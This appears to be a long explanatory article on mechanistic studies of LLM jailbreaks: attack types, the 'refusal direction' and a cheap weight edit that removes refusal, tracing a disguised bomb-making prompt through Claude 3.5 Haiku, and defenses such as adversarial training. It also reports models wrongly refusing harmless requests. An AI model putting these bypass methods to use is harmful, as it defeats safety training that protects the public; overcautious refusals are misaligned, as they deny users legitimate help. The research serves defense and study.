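# Mechanistic analyses of specific jailbreaks and the defenses they have produced

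## Jailbreaks, refusals and the tools for looking inside a model

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a longer context, that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse, typically for help with something like fraud, malware or weapons. Users began trading jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and developers have been patching their models against them ever since. In the same years, researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability have learned to read, and sometimes edit, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Several groups have used those methods to find out why particular jailbreaks work, and some have built defenses that they present as a result of the analysis. Other defenses were developed without such work.

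Jailbreaks remain a problem, though far more so for some models than for others. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute described universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested, but said that finding one was taking experts longer for certain models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had held against every attack it ran, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated cost of $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did even worse. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported getting past its safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain tried. Figures like these can reflect all of a product's safeguards, including separate filters, whereas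 most of the research on mechanisms concerns only the model's own tendency to refuse.

### Refusal training and the ways around it

A chat model starts as a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, by showing it such requests paired with refusals or by rewarding it for declining. This changes how the model tends to respond but does not delete what it learned from the original text, so a jailbreak can still elicit that knowledge.

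The attacks that recur in this literature fall into a handful of types:

- Optimized suffixes are strings of tokens, often gibberish, that a search algorithm appends to a request and adjusts until a compliant answer becomes likely. The standard algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).
- Role-play prompts ask the model to answer as a character to whom the rules do not apply.
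- Rewriting by an attacker model uses a second language model to rephrase the request, read the target's reply and try again. PAIR, one such method, finds jailbreaks within twenty queries, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).
- Obfuscation hides the request in a cipher, an encoding, another language or split-up words.
- Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's own answer, so that the model continues from them.
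- Multi-turn attacks approach the harmful request gradually over a conversation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, describe versions that work through a deceptive story.

Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviors, write it as

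ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is one of N attack prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply, y is the behavior the attacker wants, and c is a judge that returns 1 if the reply exhibits it and 0 if not. The judge matters a great deal. HarmBench's judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if, say, the code in the reply is faulty, because the benchmark is after willingness and not skill. Under the keyword-matching judges of earlier papers, Mazeika and colleagues found, merely changing how many tokens the model generates could shift the rate by up to 30%. A success rate from one paper therefore says little about a rate from another unless the judge and the settings match.

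### Two explanations from the outside

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offered two explanations for jailbreaks, based on how developers train models, before anyone had looked inside a model for the cause. The first, competing objectives, is that a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If the user asks for a reply that opens with an innocuous, cheerful phrase, training to follow instructions makes the model more likely to write the phrase, after which a refusal would be an improbable continuation. The second, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers far less than the original training text, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse in that format.

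Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by building attacks from them. They tried about thirty prompting methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 requests drawn from the developers' own safety testing, and labeled the answers by hand. For several attacks, they also tested a version without the part thought to make it work. On GPT-4, asking for a compliant opening worked on 22% of requests, while asking for a neutral greeting worked on only 6%. Rules against the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25%, and the same rules inverted worked on none. An attack based on mismatched generalization, which used a standard text encoding, showed a similar pattern. It worked on 34% of requests when both request and answer were encoded, but on 9% when only the request was. This attack depends on the model being able to read the encoding, and it had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly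 could not.

Combinations of attacks worked best, and one drew a harmful answer from GPT-4 on 94% of the requests. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. Claude v1.3 refused all the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play, but other attacks still worked on it. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that training against one type of attack does not protect against another.

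These explanations have held up well as predictions, and researchers still start from them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time. But the explanations describe a model's behavior without identifying its internal cause. When an encoded request succeeds, the model may have failed to register that the request is harmful, or it may have registered the harm and complied anyway. Both possibilities fit mismatched generalization, but they would call for different repairs. Wei and colleagues could not check which was correct because the weights of GPT-4 and Claude were secret, and they left mechanistic interpretation to future work. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their pair of factors a "prominent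 hypothesis" and the specific reasons for failure "insufficiently understood".

### Inside the model

Answering that sort of question means following a request through the network. A language model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token it keeps a running vector of several thousand numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions. With hᵢ for the vector at token i,

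h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ(next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The attention step has many attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the intermediate vectors activations, or hidden states. Because every component only adds to the stream, researchers can examine what a single head contributed and what would have happened without it.

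Much of the work on refusal examines the last few tokens before the reply begins. These usually belong to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. At that point the model has processed the whole request but produced none of its answer, so whatever determines whether it refuses or complies should be detectable at these tokens.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A good probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it when it replies. To show that it does, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, they remove or zero a component and observe what changes. In patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model refuses a plain request but answers the jailbroken version. If copying one head's output from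 the refusing run into the jailbroken run restores the refusal, then the refusal depends on something in that output that the jailbreak had altered. Here, a mechanistic analysis means one that identifies internal parts responsible for a behavior and tests them with such interventions, so a study that only trains probes or plots activations does not qualify.

### Directions and their removal

The most widely used intervention on refusal acts on a direction in the space of activations. To get one, run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at the same layer and token position, and subtract the averages:

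r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 that keeps only the direction. To remove the direction from an activation h, subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh

Here r̂ᵀh is a single number, the amount of h in the direction r̂, and multiplying it by r̂ gives a vector in that direction.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations average (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request produces h = (5, 5). Its amount along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The amount of h′ along r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the part of h at right angles to r̂ is unchanged.

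Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate r from 128 requests of each sort at every layer and every template token after the request. They kept the candidate that, on a separate validation set, best suppressed refusals when removed and produced them when added, with little other change in behavior. They therefore chose the refusal direction partly for its effect on behavior, not from the averages alone. Across 13 open chat models, removing it at every layer and every token largely stopped refusals, while adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. The same formulas are still used on newer models, such as Qwen3-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026).

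The example also shows a weakness in the method. The average harmless request, (1, 1), has a component of 1.4 along r̂. Removing the direction reduces the harmful request's component to 0, which is below the harmless average and may be a value that activations never normally take. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after this removal. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) saw performance drop in early trials and suspected the same cause. In their analysis of attacks, they therefore add back the harmless average along the direction. In the example, adding 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to h′ gives (1.64, 0.52).

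It is also unclear what such a direction represents. Models usually refuse harmful requests, so the difference between harmful and harmless averages can mix a model's representation of harm with its tendency to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses a similar formula but makes a different contrast, between refused and non-refused prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several directions that share a substantial component.

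### Adversarial training

Defenders had a method of their own well before any of this, and it came from image recognition. There, tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the remedy as a min–max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

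The inner part of the formula is the attack, which finds the change δ, from a set S of allowed changes, that maximizes the model's loss L (its error) on an input x with correct answer y. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the average loss under those worst changes. Adversarial training alternates between the two. If it succeeds, the model is safe against every change in S, but not necessarily against changes outside S.

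For images, S can be all changes too small to see. Text has no such obvious boundary. A role-play prompt is not a small change to the request it contains, and tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted by small amounts. The search is also slow. Mazeika and colleagues put the time needed to optimize one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model at 20 minutes on a high-end processor, and training needs thousands of suffixes.

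HarmBench also introduced a defense called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. It keeps a pool of attack prompts throughout training, so it never has to restart the search for the whole pool. At each training step, it draws a few prompts, improves them against the current model with a few rounds of GCG, and then updates the model. The update combines an "away" loss, −log(1 − p(harmful target | prompt)), which lowers the probability of the answer the attack aims for, with a "toward" loss, −log p(refusal | prompt), which raises the probability of a fixed refusal. A third loss on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful. R2D2 periodically resets part of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

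On a model built from Mistral 7B, this reduced GCG's success rate to 5.9%, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training, such as PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training might need to include several different attacks for the protection to generalize. The min–max formula would lead us to expect this, since their S consisted of optimized suffixes.

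"Black-box" has two meanings here. Wu and colleagues use it to describe an attacker's access to the model. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, while a white-box attacker also sees weights, gradients or activations. R2D2 is white-box by this definition because it computes gradients through every layer. The term can also describe how a defense was developed, in which case it means without an account of the model's internals. R2D2 is black-box in this sense because it involves no claim about what any layer does.

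To save time, later adversarial training methods perturb the vectors that represent the input tokens instead of searching over the tokens themselves, because gradient search is fast on vectors. This improved resistance to jailbreaks, but Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, note that nobody could explain why perturbing vectors should protect against attacks made of actual words. They offer a first theory, proved for a much simplified transformer that solves regression problems. Zhang and Birrell (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, describe existing approaches as computationally demanding and hard to scale, and propose giving more weight to the hardest examples.

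### Where a defense comes from

Defenses against jailbreaks can originate in three ways. Some come from analyzing a jailbreak, when researchers find out what an attack does inside a model and design training or a monitor to counter it. Others come from general work on hidden states, which developed ways of reading and steering activations for properties such as honesty and sentiment before anyone applied them to attacks. Representation rerouting, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text diverge from the original ones, may be an example. Still others, such as R2D2, come from training on attacks with no account of the mechanism. These origins can overlap. Yu and colleagues place their refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) at the intersection of adversarial training and the engineering of hidden states, and they also say that an analysis of attacks inspired it.

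Three kinds of evidence can show whether an analysis contributed to a defense. The easiest to collect is the source that a defense paper names, though it needs careful reading. A passage that derives a design choice from a finding is strong evidence, but a citation in a list of related work is very weak evidence, and such lists contain errors. Fu and Wang, for example, include Arditi and colleagues among the studies that introduced adversarial training on input vectors, although Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to disable refusal. Researchers also have reason to tell a tidy story in which understanding came first and the method followed.

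Publication dates can help check claims that one paper influenced another. HarmBench, which introduced R2D2, appeared in February 2024, and the paper on the refusal direction appeared in June, so R2D2 cannot have drawn on that paper's published findings. Dates are more useful for ruling out influence than for establishing it, because an earlier analysis may still have had no effect on later work. They are also less decisive when two papers appear within weeks of each other, since researchers can share drafts and discuss their work before publication.

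The most informative evidence comes from training the same model on the same data without the part of the defense based on mechanistic analysis, then measuring how much of the protection remains. Yu and colleagues ran a comparison of this form. Their method removes the refusal direction from the model's activations during part of its training on harmful requests, and their baseline uses the same refusal data but never removes the direction. A gap between the two shows that disturbing the activations helped. It does not show that the refusal direction was the right thing to disturb, because training under almost any strong disturbance might make a model more robust. Testing that would require a further control, such as a random direction of the same size or a disturbance found by blind gradient search. If the blind search does equally well, the analysis may still have saved computing time,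 a real but smaller contribution than explaining how to make the model safe.

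## Tracing a single jailbreak through a model

One way to find out why a jailbreak works is to follow a single prompt through the model token by token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a nonsense phrase and asked the model to work out the word and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word, gave one sentence of instructions, and then refused to go on. Because the same reply contained both compliance and refusal, the researchers could look for what changed in between.

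### How an attribution graph works

The neurons of a language model are hard to interpret because a typical one responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues worked instead with features, units that are active on few tokens and that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a kind of request. To obtain them, they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, define it as follows, with x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ:

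a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)

a(ℓ) lists how active each feature is, and JumpReLU sets weak activations to zero. The sum of the contributions from features at this layer and all earlier layers is ŷ(ℓ), an approximation of the MLP's output. Training penalizes both errors in the approximation and having many features active at once. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, which the researchers interpreted by reading text on which each was active.

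Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model that is easier to interpret but less accurate. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement matched the original's next token on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error terms to supply whatever the features miss. They also copy over the original model's attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one. With these corrections, the two models give identical outputs on that prompt, though they may compute them differently.

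An attribution graph is a map of the corrected model for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If three edges contribute 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3, the total is 1.4, and it is plain which source mattered most. A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, typically removing about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behavior explained. They then group similar features by hand.

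One of their harmless examples resembles the jailbreak. The model has to complete the acronym of an invented organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, after the prompt supplies the N. The graph has three main paths, one from each remaining word. Features for "Digital" promote features for writing a D in the right position, the features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G, and together they make "DAG" the likely output.

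The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original. To test one, researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and, most importantly, the reply change as predicted.

### Writing the word without representing it

Lindsey and colleagues began with the plain request, which Haiku refuses. They built a graph for the token "I" because Haiku's refusals very often open with it. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons, which combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These lead to features for dangerous weapon requests, and then to a broad cluster of features for harmful requests and refusals, which promotes "I".

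Other refusals have a similar structure. In graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. Features for particular harms, which are mostly active on ordinary text, feed into general harmful-request features, which are mostly active in conversations with a user. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them to refusal. They also suspect that the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues may represent harm in general rather than refusal itself.

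The model begins its response to the jailbreak with the hidden word, and the graph suggests that it does so without first recognizing the word. As in the harmless acronym, each word of the phrase separately promotes its own initial, and these contributions combine only in the probabilities for the next token. The model never combines them into an internal representation of a bomb, so the chain that leads from weapons to refusal never starts. Its spelling mistakes fit this account. It almost always got the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it produced a wrong or overlong ending, which would be odd if it had identified the word before spelling it.

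So at this point in the reply, Haiku had not detected the harm, one of the two possibilities Wei and colleagues left open for disguised requests.

### Joining the verb to the object

Once the word was in the reply, the model no longer needed to assemble it from initials, but it still did not refuse. It went on to restate the task, and the graphs for those next few tokens show mostly copying and ordinary grammar, with no strong path toward refusal. The phrasing of the request had also activated features for recipes, which contributed to the compliance.

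The graphs could not explain why the refusal features stayed inactive, because they include only active features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore examined the token where the model had just written the word. Two features that might relate to harm or refusal were active there, but only at about 30% and 10% of their peak on the plain request. General features for bombs and features for a how-to request were also active, but the features for making a bomb became active only a few tokens later, when the model restated the task. The researchers hypothesized that the attention heads had failed to connect "make" in the user's message with its object in the model's reply.

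To test this, they artificially activated one of the bomb-making features on the newly written word. This activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse at once. For comparison, they did the same with early-layer features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts. Across a range of strengths, refusal never became the most likely outcome, and its probability rose from negligible to at most 6%, although the model sometimes refused earlier than it otherwise would.

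This comparison is the study's strongest evidence, because both interventions act at the same point in the reply and only the bomb-making feature has the predicted effect. But the researchers had to set that feature to ten times the activation it reached later in the reply. The experiment therefore shows that the feature can trigger a refusal, but is weaker evidence that the model failed to refuse because the feature wasn't active at its normal strength.

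### Refusing at the next sentence

After the restatement, the bomb-making features reached about 80% of their level on the plain request. The model now represented what the user was asking for, but it kept answering, with only about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal. A word later, in about 30% of continuations, it mentioned dangerous materials only in general terms and declined to give specifics. Lindsey and colleagues checked each plausible alternative token by hand and found that once the model had named an ingredient, it was very likely to keep listing ingredients until it reached a comma or a period.

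These numbers are for one exact prompt. When the researchers replaced a word of the phrase with another starting with the same letter, the model was very likely to refuse right after restating the task.

With the original phrase, the model began its refusal at the start of the next sentence, with the word "However". In the graph for that word, harmful-request features combine with features that are active at sentence boundaries, but some refusal features make "However" less likely and the more direct "I" more likely. To find out what the sentence-boundary features contribute, Lindsey and colleagues set them to zero. When they kept the attention patterns frozen from the original run, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let the attention patterns respond to the change, the model kept complying.

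The results differ because freezing attention keeps the heads drawing on the same earlier tokens. The intervention then removes only the features' direct push toward "However", and the model still refuses, but in different words. When attention is free to change, removing the features also alters which tokens the heads draw on, and the refusal disappears. The sentence boundary therefore seems to matter mainly because it redirects attention, which an attribution graph does not explain.

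Lindsey and colleagues also ran a test that needed no access to the model's internals. If a new sentence gives the model a chance to refuse, a reply without sentence breaks should delay the refusal. They asked for a reply without punctuation and found the jailbreak somewhat more effective, though they illustrate this with one exchange and give no success rate.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes the delay partly to a tension between grammar and safety. Until the model finishes its sentence, features that favor completing it coherently outweigh the tendency to refuse. This reading of the probabilities is reasonable, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence about the bomb-making features. Lindsey and colleagues compare the model's difficulty in stopping to prefilling attacks, and other researchers have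 studied this tendency to continue in other models.

The other possibility occurred a few words later in the same reply, when Haiku had detected the harm but kept complying until the end of the sentence. Training on more kinds of disguise could help a model decode a request before answering, but it would not necessarily teach the model to stop partway through an answer.

### A failed jailbreak, refused for another reason

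Anthropic's researchers had also tried a weaker disguise, a prompt that gave the letters of the word one by one, and Haiku refused. They had meant this prompt as a baseline, expecting it to fall between the plain request and the successful jailbreak. Chen and Lindsey describe what they found when they traced it in the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, and ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

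The graph showed a familiar sequence in which the model put the letters together, bomb and weapon features became active, and these led to harmful-request features and a refusal. But Chen and Lindsey found no features specifically about making a bomb, which had been central to the refusals in the earlier study. The verb "make" contributed very little. The general bomb feature could not explain the refusal by itself, since it was even more active on a harmless question about detecting bombs, which Haiku answered.

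Chen and Lindsey tested whether the verb affected the reply by replacing "make" with "detect". Haiku still refused, wrongly implying that the user had asked how to create a bomb. It also refused a simple question about detection in which only the word "bomb" was spelled out letter by letter. But when they disguised the detection question in the same way as the successful jailbreak, Haiku answered in full. Further tests of its replies confirmed that spelling the word out made it more likely to refuse than an ordinary question did.

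They also traced why the refusal mentioned creating a bomb when the user had asked about detecting one. The opening words of a refusal seem to commit the model to naming something it would refuse to do, and "creating" fits with "bomb". Suppressing the features for saying "bomb" cut the activity of the features for saying "making" to 1% of its original level, and the model named a different forbidden activity. Suppressing the refusal features instead led the model to correctly describe the user's topic as bomb detection. The tendency to keep a sentence coherent can therefore prolong a mistaken refusal as well as a harmful answer.

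Why the model refused in the first place remains unknown. When Chen and Lindsey traced the early harmful-request features backward, they mostly reached error terms. They speculate that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks from the model's safety training, but they found no direct evidence. The graph still led them to a test they would not otherwise have thought to run. It also showed that similar-looking refusals can have different causes, even when the prompts differ only in how they disguise one word.

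According to the same post, some features in the graph seemed to respond specifically to bomb-making, judging by the examples in the public display. When Chen and Lindsey tried more varied prompts, one of these features responded just as strongly to usernames and code containing "bomb". The researchers had based their own labels on a different set of examples, but any account built from features depends on people interpreting those features correctly.

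### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes. According to Anthropic's summary, understanding a graph takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. In general tests by Ameisen and colleagues, one feature's influence on another in the graph predicted the effect of removing the first feature fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they disturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way, the differences between the two grew from layer to layer.

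Error terms are a particular problem for research on jailbreaks. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written in scrambled text, that Haiku refused. They could not find where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms. This did not surprise them, since such text is far from the transcoder's usual input. Many jailbreaks use unusual text, so the method is likely to be weakest on some of the prompts it would be most useful to explain.

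A jailbreak succeeds because something that normally happens in the model does not, and a graph of active features cannot show which features stayed inactive. The researchers in the Haiku study got around this by comparing the jailbreak with the plain request, which worked because they already knew which features to look for.

There has been more progress on attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain why a head attends where it does. Before normalization, a head's attention score is a product of the activations at two tokens, so they could break it down into pairs of features:

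score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + bias and error terms

Here i indexes the features at the current token and j those at an earlier token, a is a feature's activity, v is its direction, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. A large positive term means the pair of features draws the head's attention to the earlier token. The method could in principle show how a sentence boundary redirects attention toward a harmful request, but Kamath and colleagues did not apply it to the jailbreak. Their examples concern tasks such as recalling names and answering multiple-choice questions.

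In a later study of the same model, published in the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. It answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, although in most cases the model still represented the right answer internally. Accuracy fell because the attention heads that normally pick out the correct option attended to it less. A feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative interacted with features for harmful content to reduce this attention. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

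The model in this case withholds an answer instead of giving a forbidden one, so this is not a jailbreak. But the study fills two of the earlier study's gaps by covering many prompts and including attention. The explanation was still incomplete, because suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, and error terms again played a part that the researchers could not characterize.

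All of these studies are of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public, so outsiders cannot rebuild its graphs. But they can build graphs for open models with *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a free software library tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### The smallest change that restores refusal

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, also explain one prompt at a time, but automatically. Their method, LOCA, takes a request that a model refuses and a jailbroken version that the model answers. It then looks for the fewest changes to the jailbroken run's activations that bring the refusal back. Each change copies the value of one feature at one token from the refused run.

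The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's activations into interpretable directions. With v for a direction of length 1, h_j for the jailbroken run's activation and h_o for the matching activation in the refused run, the patch is

h̃ = h_j − v vᵀh_j + v vᵀh_o

This removes the jailbroken run's component along v, as in the removal of the refusal direction, and replaces it with the refused run's component. The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the original request to align them.

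There are far too many possible patches to try them all, so LOCA estimates the effect of each. It compares the probabilities for the first token of the reply in the two runs, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The estimated change in the divergence is

d = (∇KL · v) × ((h_o − h_j) · v)

where ∇KL · v is the rate at which the divergence changes as the activation moves along v, and the other factor is how far the patch would move it. If the divergence falls by 0.4 per unit and the patch moves the activation 2 units, the estimated change is −0.8. LOCA applies the patch with the largest estimated fall, recalculates everything, and repeats. On Llama 3.1 8B, the estimates correlated with the actual changes at 0.81, with larger errors in the earliest layers.

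Kumar and Ahuja tested four open chat models on jailbreaks from a collection covering 35 attack methods. LOCA restored refusal with an average of about six patches on Llama, nine on Gemma 3 27B, ten on Qwen3 8B and twelve on Gemma 2 2B, in each case at layers deep enough for the method to work well. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task generally failed even after 20 patches. Unlike LOCA, those methods average part of their estimate across tokens and choose all their patches at once. LOCA also performed worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed its token-by-token estimates and its recalculation.

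In Llama's early layers, the patches fell mostly on the user's request, while in the middle layers they shifted toward punctuation and the template tokens after the request. Lindsey and colleagues had noticed something similar in Haiku, where harmful-request features were often active on the line breaks between the user's message and the reply.

Kumar and Ahuja interpreted the patches in detail for one jailbreak, a role-play prompt that gave Llama a fictitious privileged mode and asked about obtaining firearms illegally. At layer 11, two patches restored refusal. One strengthened a harmful-request feature at the start of the model's turn, and the other weakened a coding-request feature at a punctuation mark in the prompt. They conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed the model's representation of harm and made the request resemble a harmless programming task. At layer 3, restoring refusal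 took five patches, and the explanation was less clear. The last patch strengthened a feature that is normally active on harmless questions, which Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread.

LOCA takes about seven seconds per prompt, far less than the hours needed for an attribution graph, although interpreting the early-layer patches was still slow and error-prone. The main experiments count a refusal as restored when the reply's first token matches that of the original refusal. This measure is weak because some jailbreaks make the model open with what looks like a refusal and then answer. In about 10% of Llama's cases, the refusal and the jailbroken reply began with the same word, so the first token could not distinguish them. Kumar and Ahuja also had HarmBench's judge score full replies for 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA again did better than the two earlier methods.

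A change that restores refusal need not reverse what the jailbreak did. Every patch comes from a run that ended in a refusal, so in later layers, where patches fall largely on template tokens, they may carry over the decision to refuse without revealing the reasons for it. The token-level explanations also call for some caution. When Kumar and Ahuja paired the tokens of the two requests at random, LOCA worked about as well as before, and they suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry similar information about safety. If so, the exact token a patch comes from explains little. LOCA also picks one patch at a time, so it can find a short list of changes but cannot guarantee the shortest.

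### From explanation to defense

None of these studies produced a defense. Lindsey and colleagues end their discussion of the jailbreak with open questions, such as whether models generally have trouble combining information from the prompt with information from their own reply. Kumar and Ahuja say that LOCA's token-specific patches could form the basis of a defense that adjusts a model's activations as it runs, but they leave this to future work. Building one would be difficult because LOCA needs the plain version of the request for comparison, and a deployed model receives only the jailbreak. R2D2 and ReFAT date from 2024, so neither can have drawn on the published Haiku study.

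The finding that Haiku refused at the next sentence suggests training a model to stop in the middle of a harmful sentence. However, the idea that a model has trouble stopping once it has started was already familiar from prefilling attacks. The Haiku study added a detailed account of one case, including the role of attention at the sentence boundary, but a defender could train a model to stop without knowing those details.

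Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had since moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This research includes monitoring models' activations directly and investigating the causes of unwanted behavior after it occurs.

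## Comparing activations across many jailbreaks

Claude 3.5 Haiku at first failed to detect the harm in the request, then detected it and kept answering. One prompt isn't enough to tell which failure is more common, so other researchers have compared activations across hundreds or thousands of prompts, examining each in much less detail, to find out whether jailbreaks stop a model from recognizing harm or only from refusing.

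### The refusal direction under an optimized suffix

Most of these comparisons build on the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They removed the direction, ran 100 harmful requests, and scored each reply twice, with a list of stock refusal phrases and with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The models gave unsafe answers rather than refusing in different words.

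When Arditi and colleagues instead added the direction, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. That reason suggests that the direction represents something like harm, but a model that has begun to refuse has to give some reason, even an inaccurate one. Haiku did this when it misdescribed a question about detecting bombs. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and say that it could represent harm, danger or nothing easy to name.

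They also made the removal permanent by editing every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

After this edit, no component can add anything along r̂. The edit cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and left scores on most tests of general ability nearly unchanged. The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of requests, according to HarmBench's judge, about as many as GCG obtained (79.5%) by optimizing a separate suffix for each request. On Llama 2 7B, the rate was 79.9% without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) but only 22.6% with the default one, which contains safety guidelines. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the guidelines fully explains the gap. Since the edited model still withheld most harmful answers with the default prompt, it must have some way of doing so that doesn't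 depend on the direction.

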